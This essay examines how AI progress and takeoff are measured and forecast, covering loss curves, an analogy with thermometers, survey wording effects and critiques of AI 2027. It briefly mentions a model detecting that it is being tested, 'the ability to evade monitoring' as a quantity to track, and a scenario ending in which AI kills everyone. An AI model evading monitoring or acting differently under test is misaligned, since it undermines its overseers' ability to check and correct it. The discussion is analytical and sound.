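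Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach bad behaviour. Among four Claude models given the same later training, the larger ones behaved better in automated safety tests. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at detecting that it was being tested.

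Losses would also be hard to compare between companies. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but each company uses its own data and units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Microsoft's AI chief raised the same problem, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Companies could solve it by agreeing to measure loss on a shared set of texts that nobody had trained on.

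The shapes of the curves matter most for the argument about takeoff. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The index didn't speed up nearly as much, so only the perplexity graph bends sharply in 2026. Earlier, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, perplexity hardly changed while index scores rose a great deal.

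Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration in the steeper graph to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation. The bend in the graph therefore may not mark the start of an intelligence explosion. To find out whether AI is improving AI, we have to measure automation's contribution separately, because a graph of the results can't distinguish it from the other causes.

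### Thermometers before temperature

A sceptic could object that all these people need to define intelligence before they try to measure it, because we can't know that an instrument measures intelligence unless we already know what intelligence is. On this view, without a definition we can track scores but not intelligence.

The history of temperature suggests that a vague concept can still support useful comparisons. As the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), people first judged warmth by touch. By the early seventeenth century they had glass instruments in which air or a liquid expanded as it warmed. These could show that one room was warmer than another, but they had no agreed numbers. Instrument makers tried to fix points on the scale with melting butter, the human body and deep cellars, and eventually settled on freezing and boiling water. Even then they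 had to learn that water's boiling point depends on air pressure.

A harder problem was that thermometers could agree at the fixed points, 0 and 100, and still disagree between them. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads about 44 and a water thermometer about 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly, we seem to need to know the true temperature already, and for that we need a thermometer we can trust.

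In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that thermometers of a good type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers disagreed at high temperatures if they were made with different kinds of glass, while air thermometers agreed much better. In 1848, after people had been measuring temperature for more than two centuries, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that came from the theory of heat engines and did not depend on any particular substance.

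People also used the instruments to correct the judgements they had started from. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes. Nobody could have made this correction if they had insisted on defining warmth perfectly first.

The sceptic is right that early thermometer readings could mislead. Someone with only a water thermometer would have drawn a badly distorted curve of a day's warming. The remedy was to compare instruments, and researchers can do the same with AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best index score accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon accelerated by 40 per cent in October 2024. The two tests work differently, so their rough agreement is some evidence that the change was real. Perplexity and the index disagree, which is a reason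 to distrust the shape of either curve on its own.

Companies train models with benchmarks in mind, so an AI test can become less accurate as it becomes better known. AI researchers therefore have to keep replacing their tests and checking that the new ones are comparable with the old, whereas physicists could use the same thermometer for decades.

Better measurement can also show that one word covers two quantities. In the eighteenth century, the chemist Joseph Black noticed that melting ice absorbs a lot of heat without getting warmer, which helped scientists distinguish heat from temperature. "Intelligence" may need to be split in the same way. Kaplan's alternative to a single limit is to keep loss as an early warning, but also track scores after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is the closest to Chalmers's G.

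## What imprecise wording does to forecasts

A forecast can take ten years to check, and by then people may disagree about what it meant, whereas anyone who doubts a test score can run the test again.

### The clairvoyant

Decision analysts check for imprecise wording with the clarity test, also called the clairvoyance test. A question passes if a clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper, technical report and instrument reading could answer it without asking what we meant. Wikipedia's *Talk:Clarity test* quotes a 2001 textbook by Clemen that credits the test to Howard in 1988.

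The question "Will Waymo expand to London?" is too vague for even a clairvoyant to answer. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* points out that "expand" could mean a press release from the driverless-taxi company, a permit to test its cars or a first paying passenger, and that these could come months apart. The clairvoyant would know all three dates but not which one we meant. *‘Operationalizable’ questions* quotes an example about AI from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. If we asked whether an AI will show a goal that its human creators didn't supply, the clairvoyant would have to ask how to tell one AI goal from another.

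"AI will be smarter than humans by 2035" fails too. Here are three questions that could replace it:

1. By the end of 2035, will METR have published an estimate that some AI model has an 80 per cent chance of completing software tasks that take people 2,000 hours?
2. In a poll in December 2035, will most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts agree that one commercially available AI system outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation?
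3. By the end of 2036, will the World Bank have reported a year, no later than 2035, in which world output after inflation was at least 15 per cent above that of every earlier year?

The clairvoyant could answer each of these by looking for one document. If nobody has published it, the answer is no.

The answers could easily differ. AI might complete enormous software projects, where a computer can check the result, and still do badly in jobs with unclear instructions. It might outperform professionals in every desk job while permits, clinical trials and a shortage of factories held growth below 15 per cent. Cheap robots might sharply raise output even though people were still better at teaching or law. METR might also decide it couldn't afford to pay experts for a year to time a single task, in which case the METR question would resolve as "no" however capable AI had become.

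Forecasters have given very different answers to questions of these three kinds. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2022 tournament that included superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Their median date for an AI that could pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and an old video game, was 2060. In a later survey, superforecasters put the chance of cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or transform the world as much, by 2070 at 13 per cent. They put the chance of a 15 per cent jump in world output by the same year at 3.8 per cent.

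The first of these results came from about 33 people and the other two from 78, so the gap between 2060 and the later figures may be partly due to who answered. That can't explain the difference between 13 and 3.8 per cent, because the same group gave both figures. These numbers are now four years old, but they show that reporting any one of them as "the forecast for AGI" would have been misleading.

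### Every task and every occupation

The best-known evidence that wording matters comes from AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about "full automation of labor", defined as the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

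Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50 per cent in 2047 for tasks (1,714 respondents) and in 2116 for occupations (774 respondents).

This gap of 69 years is strange, because an occupation seems to be made up of tasks. If machines can do every task of a surgeon better and more cheaply than a surgeon, it is hard to see what else they need before they can do the job. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had already found the gap in the first survey, which had 352 respondents.

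| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, and the definitions may not fully explain it. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some people may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible.

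In a cleaner experiment within the same survey, Grace and colleagues randomly chose half of the respondents to name the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half were given fixed years and estimated the probabilities. The estimated time until there was an even chance that machines could outperform people at every task was 17 years with the first method and 34 with the second. Everyone had the same definition, so a better definition of intelligence wouldn't have removed this difference.

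Another result is hard to make sense of under any wording. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050, three years after machines were supposed to be better than people at every task. Different people answered the two questions, but the averages are still inconsistent.

The survey's questions about takeoff also produced a wide range of answers. The median respondent thought it about as likely as not that the argument they read for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. In that argument, automated research makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median estimates for two years after high-level machine intelligence were a 20 per cent chance of explosive progress by then and a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans. These answers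 are consistent because they concern different claims, but a journalist could use any of them to report how many researchers "believe in" an intelligence explosion.

A more recent panel, using a definition based on occupations, gave a much earlier date than 2116. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

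The experts' 2050 means something different from the 2047 for tasks in the 2023 survey, though the dates are close. The panel's definition leaves out physical work and allows machines to cost more than people. Its date also applies only if the milestone arrives this century, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. Someone who held both views would give the milestone a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and would reach an even chance some time between then and 2065. The panel also answered more than two years after the AI Impacts survey, so we can't tell how much of the difference from 2116 comes from the wording.

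Even a careful definition can change when its authors summarise it. A footnote in the same post describes the milestone as a system that exceeds "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system better than 95 per cent of lawyers, accountants and other professionals could meet the main definition but fail this one.

### Who decides that AGI has arrived?

Disputes about wording become more heated when bets depend on them. On the prediction site Manifold, people bet play money on whether events will happen, and a question's creator normally decides the result. *Will we get AGI before 2026?* described AGI as AI that can handle many kinds of problems, as a person can, and that learns quickly and from experience. The question was part of a series covering different years, and the creator of the series later deleted their account.

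A moderator suggested settling the questions by a long Turing test with expert judges, as in another of the site's markets. Some traders objected that they had bet against AGI because they expected the creator to demand more. Others wanted the standard to be a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could take over a job done from a computer. One replied that this was too weak, because an AI could do such a job without the ability to learn quickly from experience that the description required. The moderator thought everyone agreed that AGI would have to pass a demanding Turing test, but a trader disagreed, saying that many humans would fail one.

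This argument hardly mattered for the question about 2026, because the price was 1.1 per cent. As the moderator remarked, the description was clear enough to show that AGI had not arrived. The argument will matter much more for the later years in the series, when a system might meet one definition but not another.

When a question lists exact requirements, people can still disagree about those requirements and who judges whether they are met. Metaculus, another forecasting site, has separate questions about "weakly general" and "general" AI, and at one point its forecasters' median dates were September 2027 for the first and November 2030 for the second. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* used the "weakly general" milestone. One trader bet against it because a single unified system had to do everything and had to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Another refused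 to bet because "industry experts", whom the trader thought were biased, would have to agree on the result.

Manifold's market on the harder Metaculus question, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, stood at 76 per cent, though with only seven traders. Although the Metaculus question is precise, the market about it depends on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, which is a vague criterion.

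A forecasting question can keep a vague word and still get an answer if a named person judges it. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. The question passes the clairvoyance test, since a clairvoyant would only have to find out what Bostrom said. But forecasters have to predict Bostrom's opinions as well as the technology.

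The Forecasting Research Institute misreported the answers to one such question. Its first survey described three possible levels of AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would pick each as the best match when the time came. The average answer for "rapid" progress was 23 per cent, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) at first reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. Readers noticed the mistake, and comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* record the correction.

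Even a logical person's probability of rapid progress can differ from the share of the panel they expect to pick "rapid". Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, and expects 90 per cent of the panel to pick "rapid" if it happens and 10 per cent to pick it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10, or 26 per cent. At least one panelist later said he had misread the question, so nobody can be sure what the 23 per cent measured.

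### "A fair chance"

Researchers know more about vague words for likelihood than about vague descriptions of AI. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that Cuban exiles had about a 30 per cent chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) use the case in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* as an example of the harm such phrases can do.

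Even specialists interpret these words very differently. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 per cent or less. One took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Such low figures may be reasonable, since a 10 per cent chance of an avalanche is high for someone about to ski the slope. Context changes the meaning in medicine too, where *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* found wide variation across 24 studies. On average, people took "rare" to mean 10 per cent, which is far more often than most doctors mean by it.

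Printing numbers beside probability words seems to help readers interpret them as intended. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested several ways of doing this with 924 people, including phrases such as "very unlikely (05–20%)". *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes another experiment, with 1,202 people, whose interpretations matched the intended meaning better when they saw a range of numbers, with or without the words.

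Friedman and colleagues measured how much information is lost when a forecaster has to be vague. They used 888,328 forecasts, given as exact percentages, that 1,832 people made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. The researchers divided the percentage scale into two, three or seven equal ranges, roughly as if the forecasters had been limited to that many phrases. They then rounded each forecast to the middle of its range and checked how much accuracy fell.

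They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 98 per cent to each of 50 events and 49 of them happen. The score is about 0.02. If the forecaster can use only two phrases, one for each half of the probability scale, every 98 becomes 75, the middle of the upper half. The score then rises to about 0.07, because the forecaster knew that these events were almost certain but could only say that they were more likely than not.

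The table gives the median rise in the Brier score across questions:

| Forecasters | Seven ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| All forecasters | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Vague language therefore did the most harm to the forecasters who knew the most. Across the whole group, though, sorting forecasts into seven ranges lost very little, so a small set of probability terms can preserve most of what ordinary forecasters know.

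All these experiments tested words for likelihood, so they apply to words like "intelligence" only by analogy. People who read "likely" differently still share a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, so a writer can correct the misunderstanding by giving a number. "Smarter" has no such shared scale, so a number doesn't clarify it, as Urban's machine that was "170,000 times more intelligent" showed. If someone who thinks AI will "probably" be smarter than humans by 2035 writes "70 per cent" instead, readers still won't know what has a 70 per cent chance of happening.

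We can't use the tournament to measure how much less accurate forecasts are when an event is vaguely defined, because its organisers wrote every question precisely enough to judge afterwards. People also made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the questions closed. A forecast can't be scored if people can't agree whether the event happened, and Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) note in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* that forecasting research is effectively limited to clearly expressed forecasts.

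### The right answer to the wrong question

Making a question precise also has a drawback, because people can answer the precise version correctly and learn little about what they wanted to know. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor publicly bet on whether a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under the bet's terms, a computer that judges can't reliably tell apart from a human counts as having shown human-level intelligence.

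In a 2025 experiment that a trader cited on Manifold, judges talked to a person and a machine and had to pick the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when it was told to act human. But GPT-4.5 couldn't do most people's jobs, and traders in that market still thought AGI before 2026 very unlikely. The conversations lasted five minutes, and the bet requires a much longer test, so this result wouldn't settle it. Anyone who had forecast in 1990 that a machine would fool most judges in a short conversation by 2025 would have been right, but would probably have expected such a machine to change far more than it did.

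Mathematics is a more recent example. Researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues expected solving a famous open problem to take AI the longest of 39 tasks. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI says its models have since begun to produce groundbreaking results on open problems. But in November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees on any of them. Anyone who had expected an AI that good at mathematics to be as good at everything else would have been mistaken.

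People can also agree that a milestone is important and disagree about what would follow. In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how fast AI would progress, and how society would change, if AI systems reached certain levels of skill at AI research. METR ran the survey because some people expect automated research to transform the economy and others doubt that its effects would be so dramatic. Measuring the skill perfectly would not settle that disagreement.

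Tetlock advises approaching a vague question through several precise ones. To find out whether the United States will decline as a world power, he would ask, among other things, whether it will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies before 2050. The country could lose first place but keep its alliances and its army, so the ranking alone would not be enough. Several questions would also tell us more about AI in 2035 than a single verdict on whether it was "smarter than humans". If the METR question resolved as "yes" while the panel and output questions resolved as "no", we would know that AI could handle huge software projects but had not mastered every desk job or caused a jump in growth.

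## What a rough diagram or scenario can and cannot convey

Few people who draw a takeoff curve are trying to answer such exact questions. Yudkowsky drew his line to change how people thought about Einstein, and Urban just wanted readers to form a view of AI. An informal model uses a sketch, analogy or story, rather than stated equations or measured quantities, to represent how something might happen. How precise it has to be depends on its purpose.

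### Four jobs

A takeoff drawing or story can do four different jobs:

- show that an outcome is possible
- correct a mistaken intuition
- display what its author believes
- serve as evidence that the author is right

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling described a toy model of segregation, which left out nearly everything about real cities. He put two kinds of counter on a board to represent two groups of residents. Counters could stay in mixed neighbourhoods and moved only when too few of their neighbours matched them, but they still ended up in separate blocks. The model can't explain why any particular city is segregated, but it shows that segregation can arise even when nobody wants to live apart.

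The philosophers Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2018) distinguish understanding how something could happen from understanding how it actually happens. Some toy models provide only the first kind. Chalmers's speed explosion, for example, shows that endless doublings could fit into four years, but it gives no evidence about whether real computers will behave that way.

A curve can't show that something is possible unless there is a mechanism behind it, because impossible things can be drawn too. M. C. Escher, for example, drew a staircase that monks climb forever, always returning to where they started. Bostrom's curve shows what a takeoff would look like, but only his argument about machines improving themselves can show that one could happen.

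An even simpler diagram can correct some people's assumption that AI progress must pause at the human level, as if that were the top of the scale. A line with room to the right of Einstein is enough, along with the example of chess programs, which passed the best human player and kept improving.

The distances on the line don't matter for this purpose. Harry Beck's 1933 map of the London Underground deliberately distorted distances but kept the stations in the right order, so passengers could still see where to change trains. The map misleads only people who use it to judge distances, such as when deciding whether to walk. Leicester Square and Covent Garden are less than 300 metres apart, but on the map they look far enough apart to need a train. Someone who concludes from Yudkowsky's line that AI will cross the human range in a few weeks is making the same mistake.

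A graph meant to show what someone believes only has to represent that belief accurately. If someone expects AI to improve slowly and then very fast, a curve that bends upward conveys this even without units. But the curve gives readers no reason to share the expectation, because the person who drew it chose its shape. A graph can serve as evidence only if some of its points are based on observations that could have turned out differently.

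A model known to be false can still be informative if it makes definite predictions. The philosopher William Wimsatt argued this in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories* (1987), where one example comes from early genetics. Pairs of chromosomes swap pieces by breaking and rejoining. Suppose a break falls between genes A and B in 10 per cent of cases, and between B and C also in 10 per cent. A simple model that treats breaks as independent predicts that both will happen in 1 per cent of cases. Geneticists found fewer double breaks than this, and so learned that one break makes another nearby less likely, which they could do only because the model predicted a specific number.

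A curve without numbers can't fail in this useful way.

### You are here

Expertium argued against intelligence-scale graphs because AI's abilities were so uneven in May 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could write code and speak dozens of languages, but when Expertium asked it for a text of exactly 269 words, it produced 401. No human could grow up with that mix of abilities, even in an environment designed to produce it, so Expertium thought that people and AI could not be placed on a single scale.

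The examples were soon corrected or challenged. Expertium had also written that Gemini could not finish a Pokémon video game, but had to add a correction because Gemini had already finished one. One commenter gave the 269-word task to OpenAI's o3, which got it right. Another pointed out that language models process text in tokens rather than words. For a model, the task is like asking a person to talk until they have said exactly 269 words beginning with T.

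Expertium replied that the particular task didn't matter, since models were about as good as experts at some things and useless at others, and a new model would be uneven in different places. This is a fair reply, because the objection to a single scale requires only that abilities be uneven somewhere.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the graphs. He thought people could learn something useful from them, and that many other diagrams can be misinterpreted too. But he disliked the "you are here" dot that Tim Urban had recently added.

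Byrnes did not explain his objection to the dot, but there is a good reason for it. To put a dot for today's AI on an intelligence curve, somebody has to choose a system, combine its abilities into one number and find the human level on the same scale. Gemini would be well above nearly everyone if the scale measured knowledge of languages, but below a careful child if it measured word-counting. The "you are here" dot on a hiking map is a measurement, so two surveyors would put it in the same place and a walker can use it to work out how far away the summit is.

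The drawing alone shows machines passing us at some unstated time. Adding the dot seems to let readers see how close that moment is, although nobody has measured the distance.

The commenter who had tested o3 agreed that one number described current models poorly, but expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. The commenter thought a single line would show that trend reasonably well. Expertium still disagreed. I think the commenter was right about the two ends, where almost any way of weighting the abilities ranks AI and people in the same order. The dot is a problem because it falls between those ends, where the ranking depends on the weights.

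Sceptics can also mistake a sketch for a measurement. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) drew an "observed" line of AI progress and compared it with steep dashed lines for the takeoffs that Good and Bostrom had supposedly predicted. The observed line didn't bend upward, and El Louadi concluded that the record did not support the predictions. But Good drew no curve, and Bostrom's curve has no numbers on either axis, so El Louadi had to choose where the dashed lines started and how steeply they rose.

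The observed line has a problem too, because it could not have bent even if AI systems had been inventing better algorithms. El Louadi calculated it from the growth of computing power and a standard formula for how much that growth should improve a model, and the formula leaves out better algorithms. OpenAI's measured losses did start to fall faster in 2026, though automation seems to account for only a small part of that.

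### A preschooler with a computing budget

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a chart that combined real measurements with a sketch. It appears in "From GPT-4 to AGI", the opening chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. The chart plots "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, against the year. Labels beside the curve compare GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler.

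Computing power is the best-measured part. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations and training GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵, which is 2,000 to 10,000 times as many. The gain from better algorithms is less certain because the leading companies had stopped publishing the details. Aschenbrenner inferred from prices and public research that this gain was between tenfold and a hundredfold.

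Aschenbrenner's labels are his own judgement. He compared what impressed people about each model with what would be impressive in a child of a certain age. GPT-2 could sometimes write a few coherent sentences but could barely count to five. GPT-4 did better than most high schoolers on college entrance exams. He admitted that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed", but thought it was still informative.

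He expected effective compute to grow about another 100,000-fold in the four years to the end of 2027, and concluded that this would bring another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high schooler. He therefore called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and wrote that this only required "believing in straight lines on a graph".

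It also requires believing in the labels. School years put children in order, but they don't establish what is as far above a smart high schooler as the high schooler is above a preschooler. By age, a 4-year-old preschooler and a 17-year-old high schooler are 13 years apart, so the next model would be 30, a reasonable age for a researcher. But nobody has shown that 100,000 times as much effective compute corresponds to 13 years of growing up. If we described GPT-4 as an excellent exam candidate who couldn't be trusted with a week's work, the same line would give us no reason to expect a researcher next.

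In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Trent Kannegieter (2024) started his criticism with the best-known label. He pointed out that high schoolers can do many jobs that GPT-4 couldn't, and don't usually invent court cases or suggest thickening pizza sauce with glue. He thought that putting humans and models on the same axis obscured these differences.

Some of his other evidence went out of date as quickly as Expertium's. He noted that the best score on Chollet's grid puzzles was 43 per cent, against a human average of 84, but five months later o3 scored far higher. The o3 result weakens his claim that language models can't reason, but it doesn't show that a school year is a valid unit of measurement.

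Aschenbrenner's forecast may still come true, which would support his view that more effective compute reliably brings more ability. He could have made that argument with tasks instead of school years, as he partly does in his forecast about the work of an AI researcher.

### AI 2027 as a story

The scenario *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. Its authors include Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland, and two former OpenAI researchers, one of whom is Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding, then AI research, and has a superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one ending the AI kills everyone with a bioweapon, and in the other a small committee of company and government figures controls it.

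In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) complain that such projections rely on "sometimes vague definitions". But the story's main milestone is defined more exactly than most. According to *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, one of the supplements, a superhuman coder can do the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't require it to choose which experiments are worth running. Readers can easily miss that limit, and one critic of the forecast described the milestone as an AI that could do "the job of an AI researcher".

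The belief the story displays is harder to identify. The summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it the authors' "best guess" about what superhuman AI might look like. Many readers took this to mean the authors expected superintelligence by 2027. When the authors published a forecast with longer timelines at the end of 2025, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the "doom timeline" had been delayed. Kokotajlo replied that his team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the story came out.

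The most likely year for a milestone can be earlier than the median year. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 15 per cent in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely single year is 2027, but the chance that it arrives by the end of 2029 is only 50 per cent. A scenario has to be written with the milestone in one year, so it can't show how uncertain its author is.

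### AI 2027 as evidence

Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the research supplements turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". Whether they succeed depends on the models they contain.

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examined the code behind the forecast for the superhuman coder. One of the forecast's methods extends METR's time horizon until it reaches the length of task a superhuman coder could handle. Lifland thought that length was 10 years of human work, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought it was about six weeks.

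The AI 2027 timelines forecast gave about a 40 per cent chance to a curve on which each doubling of an AI's time horizon, the length of human work it can handle, takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then about 3.6, and the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. Chalmers's speed explosion uses the same mathematics. titotal pointed out that the starting point hardly matters, since even an AI that could handle only a nanosecond of human work would reach an infinite horizon in 45 months.

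A curve that reaches infinity can still be a good approximation over a short period, so using one requires evidence that it fits. METR had only 11 data points. When titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, there was barely any visible difference in fit. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

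The AI 2027 team had also published a simple graph of an accelerating curve running through METR's data. Lifland told titotal that the forecasting model had not produced this curve, and that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. A rough curve is fine for showing what someone believes, but Alexander called it "AI 2027's prediction", and Kokotajlo posted that a new AI model's result was consistent with it. Both were using the drawing as evidence, if only weak evidence. A result that falls on this curve can't support the forecasting model, because that model predicts a different curve.

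titotal had no objection to "shoddy toy models" as an intellectual exercise, only to people treating them as rigorous research and basing life decisions on them. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty and agreed to fix several mistakes. They still thought that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that their forecast was the best available.

Their defence is stronger for the claim that the milestone could arrive by 2027 than for the specific probabilities. If several reasonable curves reach it by then and the data can't exclude them, nobody should rule out 2027. But the chance in Lifland's revised models was 25 to 40 per cent, and to defend those figures he needs reasons for giving some curves more weight than others. Publishing the code at least lets people disagree about a specific assumption. For example, *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to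 titotal, describes setting the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero because it looked suspicious.

### Checking the story against events

AI 2027 is so detailed that Lifland and Kokotajlo could use it as Wimsatt's geneticists used their false model. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they compared the story with what had happened and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. They later raised this to about 75 per cent. Nobody can make this comparison with a takeoff drawing that has no dates.

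Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent that August. The section of the story about coding automation had held up well, but the one in which China combines its AI companies into a national project had not. Their largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, but AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure.

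They also changed how they predicted coding automation. They had relied on METR's time horizon, but it was unclear which horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They now gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Their forecasts have moved in both directions:

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027, in the story |
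| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 (all the authors of the update) |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The superhuman AI researcher is a higher standard, met when a company would rather keep such AI systems and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. Even someone who could see the future might struggle to tell when either milestone was reached, since no company is likely to face the choice.

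The first and last rows of the table both list 2027, but for different abilities. A superhuman coder can carry out experiments without knowing which are worth doing.

The November change followed a report in which METR very roughly estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that help from AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent.

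On this measure reality was five months ahead of the story, although in August the same story had looked too fast on most others.

The new evidence is hard for outsiders to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data because it could have helped competitors. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline instead of a possibility.

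### Why detail is persuasive

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Even God Can’t Skip the Bureaucrats* (2025) said that the extreme concreteness of *AI 2027* made it easy to test in retrospect but harder to get right. Every added detail is one more thing that can be wrong. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of happening.

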